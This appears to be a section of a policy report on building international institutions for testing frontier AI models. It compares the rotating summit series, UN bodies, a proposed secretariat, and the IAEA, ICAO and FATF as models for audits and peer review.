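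The coalition's institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. They can download models from China and the United States, run the same tests on them and publish the non-sensitive results. They could put those results in the new repository before asking any company for access. Developers that had not signed would then have a reason to take part, if only to challenge scores they thought were wrong.

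## Could a permanent institution do what rotating hosts cannot?

A permanent institution could track what governments promise about testing and carry unfinished work from one summit to the next. It could not by itself make the United States or China open their models to inspection. Existing international bodies that deal with AI offer evidence and discussion, but none runs tests or can require them.

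The summit series has no secretariat, fixed mandate, common budget or official record of whether governments kept their promises. When the ministers' plan for shared thresholds lapsed, no official was responsible for finding out why.

### Repairing the summit series

The easiest remedy is to keep the rotating hosts and add some continuity. In the April consultation on the Geneva summit, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace found "clear frustration" with summits that produce principles but no implementation. They recommended a few practical products, with a credible way to follow them up.

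A small permanent secretariat could follow up on summit commitments. The Asia-Pacific group APEC changes its host every year but has had a permanent secretariat in Singapore since 1993. If an AI summit secretariat had five staff, each costing CHF 250,000 a year including office space and travel, it would cost CHF 1.25 million a year. Split equally among the 28 countries that attended Bletchley, that is about CHF 45,000 each, roughly a third of what Switzerland set aside for its bid to host. Cost is therefore a poor reason not to have one. Governments may be more reluctant to fund a body that would publish their missed deadlines.

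A fixed safety track would put testing on every summit's programme, whatever else the host wanted to discuss. The International Network could prepare it, since its members already meet regularly. But leaders might ignore it, as they largely ignored the side events on severe risks in New Delhi. China would also object to a track run by a group that excludes it.

The past, present and next hosts could formalize their loose troika, with each host handing over a written list of unfinished work. This would cost almost nothing. But India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the expected troika for the Geneva summit, are all outside the International Network, so they would need to borrow its expertise. Like a co-chair, a troika can't force the main host to take up a subject.

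### Two standing sources of evidence

The International AI Safety Report is the closest the summits have come to producing a permanent institution. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley to give themselves a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN have nominated advisers. It has continued under every host since. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, leaders said they would use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies, "where appropriate".

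The International AI Safety Report reviews research, including research on how well tests work, but it carries no power to test a model or request access to one. Its secretariat is in the British AI Security Institute, so the work depends heavily on one government. The United States backed the first full edition, in January 2025, but not the second.

The UN has since created a similar body with a broader political base. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and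 Paraguay against.

The panel's first report covers seven fields, from the economy to human rights, which leaves limited room for testing. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the panel more credible, but someone else has to turn a finding such as "safety tests are unreliable" into a rule about tests.

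Merging the two reports would save effort, since they share a chairman and many of their subjects. But there is good reason to wait, because the UN panel's remit lasts only three years and a specialised report can cover evaluation methods in more detail than one that also has to cover jobs and culture.

### What the UN Dialogue concluded about testing

The UN held its first annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations, delegations from 163 countries attended, far more than have joined any detailed summit text on testing. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Tanner and colleagues note that governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government without AI researchers or data centres may reasonably care more about getting them than about testing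 models built elsewhere.

On the second day, a session on safe and secure AI dealt with testing directly. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led it with Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Bogantes proposed that countries agree on a practical minimum before the next Dialogue:

- shared terms, comparable classes of risk and consistent documentation
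- incident reports that other countries can use
- methods for evaluating models in many languages
- steps towards mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates

The proposal starts with shared vocabulary and reporting and works towards recognition of test results. It sets no thresholds and does not require testing, which makes it easier for governments to accept.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said the company had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rules, but found that the same word could mean different things. In an ISO standard, he said, "transparency" means that people can explain how the model works, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. A company could therefore meet one requirement and fail the other. But Japan's representative reported that a comparison of the G7's Hiroshima framework with a South-East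 Asian one had found many more similarities than gaps.

Summing up, Finlay said trust depended on claims that others could verify, through independent third-party testing and disclosure. She called for a shared minimum baseline built on existing commitments, including those from the summits, and for work to continue between meetings so that it did not "restart from scratch each time". These were the session leaders' conclusions, and the 163 delegations did not adopt them as commitments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short version of the co-chairs' summary of the whole meeting, lists four much more general areas of convergence: the promise of AI, unequal access to it, human rights and international cooperation.

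Two months later, the session's leaders asked for more. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), Finlay and Bogantes argued that developers should release new systems only after independent testing against agreed thresholds. They also wanted a formal channel from the scientific panel to the Dialogue, and a trust fund so that poorer countries could take part. The fund would resemble that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess climate research for governments. The channel would help with testing because diplomats could ask the scientists a precise question, such as which dangerous abilities testers can measure reliably enough to regulate.

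The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after its second session, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs also rotate. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia led the first session, and two others took over in October, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Unlike the summits, the Dialogue has a joint secretariat of UN offices, so its decisions are less likely to be forgotten.

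### The Security Council and the call for a framework

On 23 September 2026, two days after Norway and Finland launched their call for mandatory testing, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

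*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio went further and called for licensing of frontier AI. A developer would then need permission to proceed, so a failed test could stop a model.

The Security Council has the most legal power of these bodies because it can impose obligations on every UN member. But the United States or China could veto any resolution imposing them, and Donald Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day before the briefing. The Council is more useful as a place to bring serious violations of rules that countries have already agreed on elsewhere.

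At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures and a testing regime. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the two leading powers compete. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the deadline. At least one candidate has called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

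| Body | Mandate | Members | Money and staff | Power over testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Review the science for governments | Independent experts, with advisers whom governments and international bodies nominate | Secretariat in the British institute | None |
| UN scientific panel | Annual assessments, for three years | 40 experts from all UN regions | UN support | None |
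| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion, with one more session planned | All 193 UN members, plus companies and civil society | Joint UN secretariat; its safety co-leads want a trust fund | None |
| UN Security Council | International peace and security | 15 countries, five with a veto | UN budget and staff | Could impose a duty, if no permanent member objected |

### Carney's "technology stability" body

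The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a body for "technology stability". The name recalls the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Carney became its chairman in November 2011, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*.

At the APEC summit on 18 November 2026, Carney called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that he proposed methods for monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. The Canadian account of Carney's meeting with Xi Jinping the day before mentions closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable. Monitoring and shared lessons would help testers decide what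 to test for but would not require anyone to run tests.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an attractive model because the United States and China both belong to it. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, without a treaty. It has a small secretariat in Basel, and its recommendations are not legally binding. Members carry them out through their own regulators, who already have authority over banks. Most AI safety institutes have no such authority over AI developers, so a similar body for AI would have much less effect unless governments also changed their laws.

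The real FSB has begun to take an interest in testing. In an August 2026 letter, its chairman, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 about cyberattacks using frontier models and asked authorities to support the safe release of these models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets the letter as a call for authorities to make sure developers test models adequately before release. Bank regulators could act by asking banks to buy only models with published test results. That would affect developers who want banks as customers, but it would not stop them from selling untested models to everyone else.

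### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the example politicians mention most often. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and it opened in 1957. At first its inspectors covered only particular facilities and materials. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and the first agreements to carry this out took effect in 1972. Comprehensive inspections therefore came almost two decades after Eisenhower's proposal.

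States accepted the inspectors partly because they wanted help with nuclear power and partly because each feared that its neighbours would build a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing similarly say they want to keep dangerous AI abilities away from criminals and terrorists. Many countries also want reliable access to American models, and the United States could offer it to those that accept common tests.

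Nuclear inspectors have physical material to measure. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and inspectors can weigh and seal it. No comparable unit exists for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, and a thief can copy a model without removing anything.

The nuclear bargain also makes inspections voluntary for the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967, including the United States and China. This made some sense when the aim was to keep the number of nuclear powers small. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out the two countries whose models most need testing.

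Inspectors can also miss what a country does not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. Governments agreed on broader inspection rights in 1997, but each country can choose whether to accept them. A body that tested only the models on a developer's official list would have the same weakness.

### Aviation audits

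The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) took even longer to begin compulsory audits. Governments signed its founding convention in 1944, and it opened in 1947. It had written safety standards for half a century when, in 1999, it began regular, compulsory audits of whether governments applied them.

Countries accepted the audits because their airlines need permission to land elsewhere. In 1992 the United States had begun checking whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly, and it restricted flights from countries that failed. An international audit was easier to accept than one by the United States alone. ICAO still can't ground an aircraft, but other governments can use its findings when they decide which airlines to let in.

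ICAO's auditors mainly examine a government's laws, inspectors and procedures. In an AI version, auditors would check whether a country's testers have legal access to models, enough trained staff and a way to act on a bad result. They could do this without seeing dangerous prompts or a company's model weights, so they would avoid many of the secrets that make joint testing difficult.

Audits would be harder to enforce for AI than for aviation because AI models don't have to pass through a border. A government can turn back an aeroplane from a country that failed its audit, but anyone can download that country's open-weight models. Most governments would also fail an audit immediately because they have no testing body, and they would lose little by failing.

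### Peer review of financial rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, was much quicker. The G7 created it in Paris in 1989, and within a year it had published forty recommendations. Its members began reviewing one another in the early 1990s, and they never signed a treaty. Its secretariat is at the OECD. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies.

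Reviewers from other countries read a country's laws and visit to question its officials, and then the members discuss the report. Since 2013 they have graded separately whether a country has the right rules and whether those rules work. The distinction would matter for AI because a government could pass an excellent testing law and then never use it to block a model.

FATF's strongest pressure comes from its public list of countries with serious weaknesses. It first named uncooperative jurisdictions in 2000. Banks elsewhere treat customers from a listed country as riskier, which makes payments and loans slower or more expensive. Suppliers of advanced chips and cloud computing might be able to put similar pressure on countries listed for AI, because a few companies control much of the world's supply. But most of those companies are American, so a list would have little force against the United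 States.

FATF also had a set of recommendations to review countries against, while AI testing has only the general guidance on records and methods. Critics have long complained that FATF puts more pressure on small, poor countries than on its powerful members. A similar body for AI could easily spend its time criticising governments of countries with no frontier developers.

| Model | Why states accepted scrutiny | Time to build | Present for AI | Missing for AI |
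|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Access to nuclear technology; fear of new nuclear powers | 19 years from proposal to comprehensive inspections | Major powers' shared interest in keeping dangerous abilities from others | A material to count; willingness of the leading powers to accept inspection |
| ICAO | Airlines' need to land abroad | 55 years from convention to compulsory audits | Some agreed methods and a few national testers | A border that the product must cross |
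| FATF | Access to the world's banks | A few years to the first reviews | Willing countries; concentrated supplies of chips and computing | Agreed recommendations; pressure that works on the United States |

AI testing could adopt FATF's peer reviews and use them, as ICAO uses its audits, to assess the quality of a government's oversight. Reviewers from two or three institutes would visit another institute and check whether it keeps proper records, compares its LLM judges' scores with people's and gets the access it needs. At four visits a year, they could cover all 11 existing testing bodies in less than three years. They would first need to agree on questions, and the International Network's guidance could supply the ones about automated tests.

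### The case against a new body

Critics say a new international body would be too slow. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that many UN processes date from the age of telegrams and can't keep up with algorithms. The IAEA and ICAO both took decades to start full inspections or audits, which supports this criticism.

The body could also become a place for political fights. Members might bargain over who led it and where it was based, or block a report critical of an ally. If it decided by consensus, a single government could hold up a new test. The Dialogue's consultation suggests that many countries would want it to prioritize spending on access to AI over spending on testing.

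A permanent institution could also duplicate work already under way. At the July session, Australia argued for building on existing work, including ISO's standards and the summits, instead of creating frameworks from scratch. China has already founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, and another new body could deepen the split. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which one participant thought the UN should act like an orchestra conductor, coordinating the players without replacing them.

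These objections are convincing against a large treaty organisation with inspectors, because governments have not agreed on what the inspectors would measure or what result would count as a violation. The objections are much weaker against a small secretariat, which would not need a treaty and could leave technical work to the institutes. The International Network produced its first guidance within months, so international work on testing does not have to be slow.

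Rotating hosts has not prevented politics or duplication either. The New Delhi summit, a Chinese research institute and the signatories of the Paris Declaration have each announced a shared collection of benchmarks or test results. A secretariat could at least ask them to use the same format.

Governments that fear creating an organisation they can never close could give it a mandate that expires. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) worked under temporary mandates for its first thirty years, until its members made it permanent in 2019.
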